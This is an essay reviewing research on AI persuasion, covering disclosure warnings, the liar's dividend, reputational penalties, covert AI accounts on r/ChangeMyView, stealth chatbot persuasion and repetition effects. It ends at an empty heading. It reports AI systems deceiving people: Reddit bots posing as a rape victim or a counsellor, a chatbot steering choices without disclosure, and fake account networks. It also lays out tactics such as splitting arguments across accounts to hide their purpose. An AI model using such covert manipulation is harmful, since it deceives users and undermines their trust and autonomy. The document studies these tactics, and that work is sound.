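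A warning about AI persuasion could stop protecting people over time even without a sleeper effect in the strict sense. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 6.3 points with a disclosure of its intent. If people who saw no notice kept 40% of the change after a month, they would still be about 5 points from where they started. People who saw the disclosure would end up in the same place if they forgot it but remembered the arguments equally well. Their opinions would have drifted back slightly, from 6.3 points to 5, but the disclosure would no longer reduce the chatbot's effect. A follow-up survey could test this. The loss of protection matters less over longer periods, since Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of only 1.9 points after several months even without a disclosure.

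### The liar's dividend

General doubt can help people deny something true. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander on trial for war crimes who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by suggesting that someone cloned his voice. The claim may help him procedurally even if the judges don't believe it.

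The best evidence comes from five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as fake news or a deepfake. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents.

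Both kinds of response increased support for politicians when participants had read about the scandal. Claiming the scandal was fake worked better than staying silent or apologising, but it largely failed when participants had seen the scandal on video.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit comes from doubt. The false claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and they generally left trust in the media unchanged. Some supporters may have believed the story but welcomed an excuse to stand by their politician. Schiff and colleagues describe claims of misinformation as at least as effective as a plain denial, so it is also unclear how much the existence of fakes adds to the old tactic of simply denying a story.

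The results for video may not last. They date from 2024 or earlier, when good fakes were rarer, and people may dismiss real videos more readily as fakes improve. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the earlier evidence on audiovisual material inconclusive.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that a genuine recording is fake, as judged by someone who can't verify it. The book uses this definition to examine cryptographic signatures, which a camera can attach to a recording and a forger can't copy. Suppose 100 genuine recordings of politicians circulate alongside 20 fakes. A viewer who can't tell them apart should give each one a 17% chance of being fake. If 80 of the genuine recordings now carry signatures, nobody can plausibly deny those, but the unsigned recordings are 20 genuine ones and 20 fakes, so the chance that an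 unsigned recording is fake rises to 50%. A bystander who films a politician taking a bribe on an old phone that can't sign recordings would then have a harder time convincing anyone than she does now.

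## Penalties for those who use AI to persuade

A campaign can end up worse off for using AI even if its messages persuade people as well as ever. People who learn about the practice may avoid the campaign in future, trust it less, or support rules against using AI this way. In an invented example, a charity's chatbot brings in £20,000 in one-off gifts, but 300 regular donors dislike the idea and cancel gifts of £10 a month. After seven months the charity has lost £21,000 in regular gifts, more than the chatbot raised.

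### Judging a campaign's chatbot in advance

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions about the issue but not about the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked about the sender. They recruited 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign that took a different position from theirs.

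In the description, the campaign wanted either to inform people or to persuade them, and it used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Each participant read one of the four versions, chosen at random, so about 450 people in each country read each version. They then rated the outreach on seven-point scales. The table shows how much persuasive intent and AI contact each changed the ratings.

| | Persuasive intent, US | Persuasive intent, UK | AI contact, US | AI contact, UK |
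|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Sender penalty | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The margins of error are between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Of the four differences in willingness to take part, only the British one for persuasive intent is statistically significant. All the differences on other measures are significant.

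Persuasive intent made people feel more pressured, by about half a standard deviation in both countries. A chatbot added little to that feeling (0.11 SD in the United States and 0.17 in Britain), yet it lowered opinions of the sender by about 0.4 SD, somewhat more than persuasive intent did. Reactance therefore can't explain most of the objection to chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people see chatbots as breaking the norms of campaigning because, unlike a human campaigner, a chatbot can't hold a conviction or answer for what it says. In an analysis they had not preregistered, AI contact raised agreement that the outreach was "not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasive intent did.

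Even so, people were as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human, and the confidence intervals rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness had little room to fall because few people wanted to discuss a cherished issue with an opposing campaign in the first place, but the data show that it did have room. Average willingness was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain on a scale that starts at 1, and persuasive intent did lower it in Britain. A campaign that monitored only its reply rate might therefore not notice that it was losing trust.

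In the United States, the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade added together, within the margin of error. In Britain they partly overlapped. The published estimates imply that a chatbot increased the British sender penalty by about 0.63 points when the campaign wanted to inform people but by only 0.33 when it wanted to persuade them. Neither result supports Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's prediction that persuasive intent would do more damage when it came from a machine. A persuasive chatbot still had the worst ratings overall, with a sender penalty about 0.9 points higher than that of a human offering information.

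This result suggests that groups may face criticism even for a purely informative chatbot. However, the informative chatbot in the experiment belonged to a campaign on the other side of the issue, and people might judge one from an election office quite differently.

People who saw AI as riskier penalised its use more. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale increased the chatbot's sender penalty by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.17 in Britain. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with one is less embarrassing. A campaign that used AI could reach these people while annoying others.

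Participants in all of these ratings only imagined the encounter. People who are asked whether a practice is acceptable tend to judge it on principle, and that judgment may be harsher than their reaction to a courteous chatbot that answers their questions. In the same researchers' later experiment with real conversations, telling people that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade hardly increased their anger. Choosing an issue that people cared about deeply probably also increased the penalty for persuasive intent. However, many voters will only hear about campaign chatbots in the news, and an imagined encounter is a reasonable stand-in for that.

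### Whether parties pay for deception

The campaign in these descriptions had no name or record, so participants had little else to judge it by. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested penalties on the two main American parties, using data from 2024. They first asked 1,199 Americans about 15 uses of AI. Deceptive uses were the least popular. 70% thought using AI to fake grassroots support on social media violated norms, compared with 48% for using it to allocate a campaign's resources. 64% thought automated interaction violated norms, although the researchers had classed it as routine campaign operations.

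Researchers told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates, and told the rest nothing. Partisans agreed that their own side had broken a norm, but they didn't rate their party lower, and neither did opponents or independents. Equivalence tests ruled out any substantial change in favourability in all three groups.

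Individual candidates might still lose support. The accusations in the descriptions were against candidates, but the researchers measured opinions of the whole party, which rest on decades of other information. A Democrat who dislikes deepfakes is unlikely to prefer the Republicans because of one, but in a primary she could easily switch to another Democrat.

People did become more willing to restrict AI itself. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the party experiment, support for a halt rose among Democrats regardless of which party had used AI deceptively.

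A party that deceives voters therefore keeps whatever it gains, while the risk of stricter rules falls on every organisation that uses AI. That gives each party little reason to hold back, even if all of them would prefer to avoid the rules. The rules may also never be adopted. Jungherr and colleagues cite American gun control as an issue where persistent public concern has not led to legislation.

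Real campaigns have so far provided little evidence that using AI to persuade helps or hurts those who do it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that nothing yet shows AI persuading people outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than success in experiments. One obstacle is that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations, as Kalla (2026) notes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A successful covert operation would also leave little public evidence.

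Well-documented cases of a campaign losing votes or donors over AI outreach are just as hard to find. The texting campaign in Wisconsin shows why, since its organisers know that about 1% of recipients replied but can't tell from the reply rate what the other 99% thought of the sender. Campaigns could find out cheaply by sending some voters an opening message from an AI assistant and others the same message from a volunteer, then comparing how many opt out of further texts and how many donate later. The comparison with a volunteer matters because people dislike ordinary campaign texts too.

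### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The best-documented penalty for covert AI persuasion fell on researchers from the University of Zurich, who secretly used AI accounts to post arguments on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. On this Reddit forum, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view.

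The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft summary that they later withdrew. LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another LLM picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. For some posts, an LLM also went through the author's history to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. These personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post, 9% for replies from a model trained on earlier winning comments, and 3% for human comments.

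This is some evidence that AI can persuade people who haven't signed up for a study, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The human figure includes every casual reply, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 out of 1,061. If every deleted post counted as a failure, the AI's overall success rate would be roughly 7%. Deltas also can't show whether an argument made someone more certain of their original view, because the forum has no award for that.

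The accounts also used false identities. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, reported in their announcement *META* (2025) that one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again, after it had approved arguments based on values.

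The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher. It also said that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment.

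The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, and one information scientist called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then announced an investigation and stricter ethics reviews. It also said the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

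The outcry followed the researchers' own disclosure. The draft summary reports that during the four months, no user had raised a concern that AI might be writing the comments. Reddit's spam filters did eventually shadowban 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. The filters look for spam, so they may not have identified the text as AI-written.

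Much of the anger concerned research ethics. The moderators objected to researchers manipulating members without asking, not to research itself. They had helped other academic teams, and they contrasted the experiment with an OpenAI study that used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. A campaign that manipulated members without asking would probably provoke similar anger, but the forum would have had fewer ways to punish it, because a campaign would not face an ethics commission or need a journal to publish its results.

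The forum may also have been harmed. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch wrote that if such bots became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". If many people felt that way, human commenters with honest arguments would lose influence because of bots they had nothing to do with.

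### What the hidden accounts wrote

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to classify 1,532 of them. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity for itself, such as a profession or a traumatic experience. In 67%, it either did this or referred to the identity of the person it was answering. It appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies in 75% of comments and to personal experience in 65%. An AI has no personal experience, so any first-person stories were invented.

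Disagreement appeared in 93% of the comments, and 73% included some concession or agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of the forum, in which human commenters disagreed and agreed about equally often and mostly didn't appeal to any authority. They consider the accounts unusually adversarial. I'm less sure, because the forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. Jaidka and Ahmed recommend a comparison with human replies in the same discussions, which would settle the question.

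The appeals to experience matter more for penalties. A forum member who gave a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view, to a supposed trauma counsellor had relied partly on a person who didn't exist. Learning that the counsellor was fictional removes a reason for the change of mind, whereas an AI label on a sound argument doesn't. Covert persuaders who invent identities may therefore lose more when discovered than those who only hide their use of AI, though they lose nothing if nobody finds out.

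### Which senders have something to lose

A sender that cares only about results will use a covert tactic if

*gain > chance of discovery × loss if discovered*

Suppose secret AI conversations are worth $100,000 to whoever runs them. An established charity that would lose $2 million in donations if caught should avoid them when the chance of discovery is above 5%. A committee that exists for one ballot measure and has only $50,000 to lose would profit even if discovery were certain.

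Senders who need the same people again lose more. Companion apps' emotional farewells, for example, kept users chatting but also made them more inclined to quit and to criticise the app, and a subscriber can switch to a competitor within minutes. American parties also depend on the same voters year after year, but most of those voters have no acceptable alternative, which may be why the deception in the 2024 experiment did the parties so little harm. Reputation therefore deters a sender only if people can easily take their money or support elsewhere.

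Penalties also require people to know whom to blame. The Zurich researchers had identified themselves, and their university could warn them. If they had kept quiet, they might have faced no penalty beyond the spam filters. Their treatment may discourage other academics from running such experiments, but it gives covert operators another reason never to disclose anything.

Some operators sell this anonymity. Moure and Strauss (2025), in *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)*, summarise an Anthropic report on a business that used Anthropic's model Claude to run dozens of fake social media accounts for various political interests. The accounts had no reputation to protect, and a client could deny any connection with them. A foreign government has even less to fear, because the voters it targets can't vote against it. If penalties for named senders became severe, a campaign's enemies could also send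 crude AI messages in its name.

Public anger can still affect anonymous senders indirectly, through the companies they depend on. An AI company can close a customer's account, though it can't stop someone from running a downloaded model. A platform can remove fake accounts no matter which model wrote their posts. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its automated tools for detecting similar activity. Better detection would make every covert campaign on the site more expensive, including those whose operators nobody identifies.

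## Exposure, repetition and covert persuasion

Jaidka and Ahmed classified comments that hidden accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, where people ask strangers to argue with them. Most people never ask for this, so anyone who wants to persuade them with a chatbot has to invite them into a political conversation, which most will decline, or slip the arguments into conversations about something else. A field experiment published in November 2026 tested the second approach for eight weeks and changed opinions very little. People may have resisted the arguments, or they may rarely have encountered them.

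### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took the other side

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation that was openly meant to persuade them.

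| | Shift in attitude (SD) | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, these shifts would be about 1 and 9 points. The larger is close to the 9.4-point average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The effect of stealth persuasion may be zero. If the three groups were equally large and people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), the margin of error would be about ±0.05 SD. The result would then be consistent with both no effect and an effect of 0.08 SD.

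The overt conversation showed that an AI could change the minds of people like these about this policy. Fixed opinions therefore can't explain why eight weeks of covert persuasion achieved so little.

### Rare topics, thin arguments or resistance

At least three explanations remain. The policy may seldom have come up, the arguments may have been too brief to persuade anyone, or people may have noticed the arguments and resisted them. Averages can't distinguish between these explanations, as some invented examples show.

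| Explanation | What might have happened | Average shift (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| The topic seldom arose | 10% of users met a full argument and moved 0.36 SD, and the rest met nothing | 0.036 |
| The arguments were diluted | Everyone met a few brief arguments and moved 0.036 SD | 0.036 |
| Some people resisted | 55% moved 0.36 SD towards the chatbot's position and 45% moved equally far away | 0.036 |

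Other evidence makes the first explanation plausible. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how often politics comes up in three large collections of chatbot conversations. The share was 3.3% in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat. The ShareChat figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary use, because it comes from conversations that people shared publicly, and people are more likely to share interesting ones.

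If each participant had five conversations a week, or 40 over the eight weeks, one or two would be political at a rate of 3.5%. If one political conversation in 20 touched on the policy in question, only about 7% of participants would discuss it. Even if the chatbot then argued as effectively as in the overt conversation, the average shift would be 0.07 × 0.36, or 0.025 SD. The figures of five a week and one in 20 are guesses, and a chatbot could find more openings if it treated a question about rent or a tax return as a chance to discuss economic policy. Under these assumptions, though, the rarity of relevant conversations could alone account for most of the result.

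It is harder to judge how much dilution weakens a hidden argument, which has to fit inside the answer to another question and may be only a sentence or two long. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a conversation in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. Halving the AI's text did not detectably weaken the effect, and belief in the theory still fell by 13.8 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was much weaker when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. A short argument can therefore work if it contains facts, although half of a long debate is still much longer than an aside in an answer about mortgages.

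Resistance seems the least likely main cause. People in the overt conversation could much more easily tell that the chatbot wanted to change their minds, yet their views shifted ten times as much. For resistance to explain the gap, people would have to resist hidden arguments far more than open ones. This may happen to some extent, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may find a political aside more irritating than a debate they agreed to have. But Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, which makes widespread resistance to occasional asides even less likely.

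Fading probably contributed too. The stealth group would have received some of its arguments weeks before the final survey, whereas the overt conversation came at the end. If the arguments came evenly over the eight weeks, and their effect shrank to 40% of its size each month, as GPT-4o's roughly did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about half of their combined effect would have remained. Fading could therefore explain a twofold difference but not a tenfold one.

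Researchers could use the chatbot's logs to distinguish between these explanations by comparing people who raised the policy with the stealth chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. Comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, because people who bring up a policy unprompted probably care about it more. If the gap between the two groups were close to 0.36 SD, the main problem would have been that the topic seldom arose. If the gap were small, researchers could read the transcripts to see whether users had objected to the arguments or ignored them.

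### When the user brings up the topic

Shopping experiments avoid the problem of rarity, since everyone who uses a shopping assistant wants to discuss products. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes ReadmentorAI, a chatbot that helped people choose a book. When the researchers instructed it to favour a particular book, it mentioned that book twice as often, and 36% of participants switched their choice.

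When the researchers asked directly about steering, 38.8% of participants did not correctly guess that the chatbot was steering them. The steering also worked on those who did guess correctly. It seemed to work better on those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Because they were asked directly, some who guessed correctly may not have suspected anything during the conversation.

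*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a similar situation with a real catalogue of e-books. One chatbot had instructions to nudge people towards sponsored books, and another had instructions to do so without being noticed. Afterwards, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Persuasion changed which book people chose but did not detectably reduce how much they valued it. People who are happy with a purchase have little reason to feel manipulated afterwards.

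A shopper's choice of novel is much easier to influence than an opinion about taxes, because most shoppers have no position to defend. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that hidden persuasion is inherently weak. It can work well when the user has already raised the subject and wants advice. This is roughly the situation of a voter who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot measure.

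### The price of being open and the price of hiding

Overt persuasion works well on people who take part, but they have to agree to it and can recognise it as persuasion. Being ignored may limit a persuader more than being recognised does. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the researchers estimated at least a 97% probability that the AI had kept at least half of its usual effect.

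This result is more favourable to the persuader than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, where disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its effect on policy attitudes. The difference may be due to how much new information people got from each notice. Someone whose conspiracy theory is being challenged can tell without a notice that the AI disagrees with her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which would make most people more suspicious.

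Finding willing participants is a bigger problem. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign during the 2026 American midterms, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to an AI texting bot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about one targeted voter in 300. The reply rate may partly reflect the texts' purpose, since CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texting mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

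Stealth persuasion does not require the user to ask about a policy, but the chatbot has to wait until the conversation reaches a related topic. A chatbot that raised the policy in every conversation would reach nearly all of its users, but many of them would notice. Hiding the attempt therefore partly conflicts with making the argument often, unless the conversation is already about politics.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies. That follows for campaigns that have to attract people to their own chatbot, but less clearly for a company that already runs a popular one. In Kalla's experiment, the stealth effect was about 9% of the overt effect, so an overt campaign would need to hold conversations with about 9% of the users a stealth campaign reached to move average opinion as far. With a response rate of 1.7%, the overt campaign would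 move it less than a fifth as far, even if everyone who replied had a full conversation.

A shift of 1 percentage point among 50 million users would be 500,000 people, enough to decide a close national election if their votes changed as well. The actual number could be much smaller, or zero, given the margin of error. The company would also be running a secret operation across millions of recorded conversations, any of which a user or an employee could publish. If exposed, it could lose paying customers, which an anonymous network of fake accounts does not have.

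Eight weeks is a short test of a chatbot that someone might use for years. Chen and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust and grow attached to them. If every eight-week period added another 0.034 SD without fading, a year of stealth persuasion would add up to about 0.2 SD. If the effect instead shrank each month to 40% of its previous size, the total would level off at about 0.04 SD, however long the campaign lasted. The second estimate is probably closer, although the part of an attitude change that lasts for many months could slowly accumulate.

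The experiment also covered only one economic policy. People ask chatbots about subjects such as their health much more often, so a stealth persuader working on vaccines or diets would get many more chances to influence them. A user who asks whether a treatment is safe also wants the answer, while someone asking about something else has no particular reason to think about an aside on economic policy.

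### Attention as the scarce resource

Consistent with the field experiment, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that content of ordinary persuasiveness with a huge audience usually has more overall effect than highly persuasive content with an ordinary audience. Suppose a typical post reaches 10,000 people and moves each by half an attitude point, for a total of 5,000 points. Making the post three times as persuasive would raise the total to 15,000, while spreading the original post to a million people would raise it to 500,000.

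Chen and colleagues estimate how many votes a chatbot and advertisements could each win through real channels. A chatbot that talked to all of the roughly 110,000 active American users of the survey platform Prolific would win about 5,500 votes. A month of unskippable YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million people and win about 21,000 votes on the lowest expert guess of how well advertisements work outside a survey, or almost 300,000 on the median guess. The chatbot figure may be too high, because people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta advertisements.

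Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and considers it difficult to get people's attention and harder still to change opinions they already hold. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns in what people see and do. On this view, people who skip political news will also skip political chatbots, while people who follow politics closely will see AI-written arguments among many others and will often have firm opinions already.

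Tadepalli looks for traces of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing that polls partly missed, Republicans should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

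This is weak evidence about whether AI can persuade. Viewers can't question or argue with an AI-generated video advertisement, so it lacks the back-and-forth that made chatbots more persuasive than written messages in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Other events that year also affected the election result, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. The polls can't show whether the advertisements worked either, because they would already have included any voters the advertisements persuaded early.

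The evidence about attention is stronger than the evidence about votes. Campaigns can count replies, and few people replied to the texts in Wisconsin, to Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement or to the bot that Tadepalli mentions. But people can choose not to reply out of hostility as well as inattention.

### When voters go to the chatbot themselves

People are starting to ask chatbots about politics without any campaign inviting them, which weakens the argument from attention. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes American voters who used AI before the midterms to research their ballots and to decide whom to vote for. These voters were already paying attention to the chatbot and wanted its advice.

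*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that so far only 8% of American adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 election. Most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. That is still about 20 million people. If a chatbot argued for one side in all of those conversations and moved people by 0.36 SD, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.03 SD, close to what eight weeks of stealth persuasion achieved among regular users of the chatbot.

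That calculation assumes that every popular chatbot pushes in the same direction, which nobody has shown. Users could also compare answers from different companies' chatbots. The assumption is more realistic in a country whose government controls what its chatbots may say. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* names this as one of two settings where AI's political effects are likely to be greatest, because the regime could build its preferred account of events into the technology. The other is among less capable groups, for whom AI makes it cheaper to produce content and monitor people.

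The people who ask may also be easier to persuade than average. A voter who has already chosen a presidential candidate has little reason to consult a chatbot about that race, but she may know nothing about the candidates for county judge. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that political conversations were longer on average than others, and concludes that using AI for politics is more like working through a problem than looking up a single fact. Longer conversations give a biased chatbot more chances to argue and the user more chances to notice a slant.

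### Hearing the same argument again

Persuaders can repeat a message that reaches people only briefly, but repetition can either help or harm it. In experiments published in 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same recorded argument one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. Counterarguing fell at first and then rose, even though students remembered more of the arguments the more often they heard them.

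Cacioppo and Petty's explanation has two stages. At first, repetition gives people more opportunity to take in the arguments. After that they have nothing left to learn, so they get bored or annoyed and start looking for objections. The fall in agreement after the third hearing is a loss of earlier gains, not a reversal of opinion. The pattern also depends on the quality of the arguments. In a later experiment, published in 1989, they found that hearing a message three times instead of once made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so.

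Advertisers call the later decline wear-out. In 2015, Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend pooled experiments on advertising and found that attitudes towards a brand peaked after about ten exposures. Repetition helped more when the exposures were spread out and people cared little about the product. Both conditions help explain why the students' agreement fell so much sooner, since they sat through a full argument several times in a row. Wear-out would probably also come sooner for a voter who gets the same long text every evening than for one who notices a slogan once a week.

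Message fatigue is weariness with a whole subject, so a campaign can cause it without repeating a sentence. It also depends on the audience. In the climate study summarised by the Harvard School of Public Health, only people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority grew tired of the messages. Nobody can say in general how many messages are too many. Skurka and Keating (2024) write in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* that theories of repeated exposure have largely failed to specify how negative reactions develop over time.

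Researchers also struggle to measure how much the positive effects build up. Baum and colleagues gave up trying after an experiment that began with 7,393 Americans, who read articles for or against legalising marijuana in one or both of two weekly sessions. By the third session, 4,526 were left. A second exposure probably adds less than the first, and halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

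The earlier studies that Baum and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, a second dose of partisan news moved opinions further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition had no further effect. Exposure to the other side's arguments can also cancel the persuasive effect. These findings suggest diminishing returns, which would limit mass persuasion even without reactance.

### Why familiar claims seem true

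People rate statements they have met before as more likely to be true than new ones, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it in 1977. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues found an average effect of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, depending on whether researchers compared ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new statements or with earlier ratings of the same statements.

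The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that people find familiar statements easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Further repetition keeps increasing belief, but by less each time. In a 2021 study, Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people trivia statements as many as 27 times. Belief kept rising, and it rose most the second time people saw a statement.

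Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the decline that Cacioppo and Petty found. A trivia statement is one sentence long, few people have any stake in it, and it doesn't call for any action. Students who heard a case for a policy had something to object to and minutes to think of objections. Neither result transfers directly to political persuasion. A candidate who keeps saying that crime is rising may make people more convinced of it but also more tired of the candidate.

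How hard people are thinking may determine which effect is stronger. *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time* reports three studies on how long people spend with a persuasive message. In the first, set in a mock trial, longer exposure had no effect on people who were free to concentrate, but it made a message more persuasive to people who were also doing another mental task. Distracted people scrolling through a feed are closer to the second group, so they may be more vulnerable to repetition than attentive readers, although they are also less likely to take in a detailed argument.

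Warnings don't reliably prevent the illusory truth effect. In experiments reported in 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that seeing a false headline once made it seem more accurate later, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. A label can therefore reduce belief in a claim at the time, but seeing the claim still makes it more familiar. Repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

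### One sender with many voices

A campaign could use an LLM to repeat one conclusion in many forms, such as a thousand posts against a housing plan, each with a different argument, style and apparent author. This should delay wear-out, because people would keep seeing something new. In 1990, advertising research by David Schumann, Petty and Scott Clemons found that varying an ad's superficial features helped with people who had little interest in the product, while varying its arguments helped with those who had more.

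Varied arguments may persuade more when they come from separate sources. Stephen Harkins and Petty found in 1981 that three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three. They proposed that people think harder about each argument when it comes from a new person. Using several speakers helps only if the arguments are good, since people who think harder about weak arguments find more to object to.

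In 1987 Harkins and Petty showed that the advantage of several speakers over one depends on the speakers seeming independent. It disappeared when students learned that the speakers had worked together as a committee. A network of AI accounts is even less independent than a committee, so exposing it as a single operation should remove the benefit. But readers would have to learn that the accounts were connected and remember this when they next thought about the issue.

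Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular. In a 2007 study by Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues, people estimated that an opinion had wider support after reading it three times from the same member of a group than after reading it once. Their estimates were highest when three different members expressed it. People therefore don't fully correct for repetition by one person, even when they can see that it is one person, and fake accounts would hide that from them.

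Splitting arguments across accounts could also conceal their purpose. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that adding arguments to a message makes its source seem more expert, but also more intent on persuading. Fifteen reasons to oppose a housing plan look like campaigning when one account posts them all, but like the concerns of different neighbours when fifteen accounts post one each. Each account seems less expert, but readers have less reason to suspect persuasion.

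The studies behind these predictions used short lists of arguments, brief advertisements or a handful of speakers, and the researchers made sure that participants saw them. On a social network, posts can go unread, and then their variety and apparent independence have no effect. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, which Tadepalli discusses, covered five operations that used the company's models. None rose above the second level on a six-level scale measuring how far such operations spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

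## What the history of propaganda shows about backlash

Experiments on AI persuasion follow people for months at most. Twentieth-century propaganda campaigns ran for years and reached whole populations, so people had time to discuss the propaganda with each other, get bored of it and discover its lies. If people develop resistance to mass persuasion over time, these campaigns should have provoked it.

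### Distrust after the First World War

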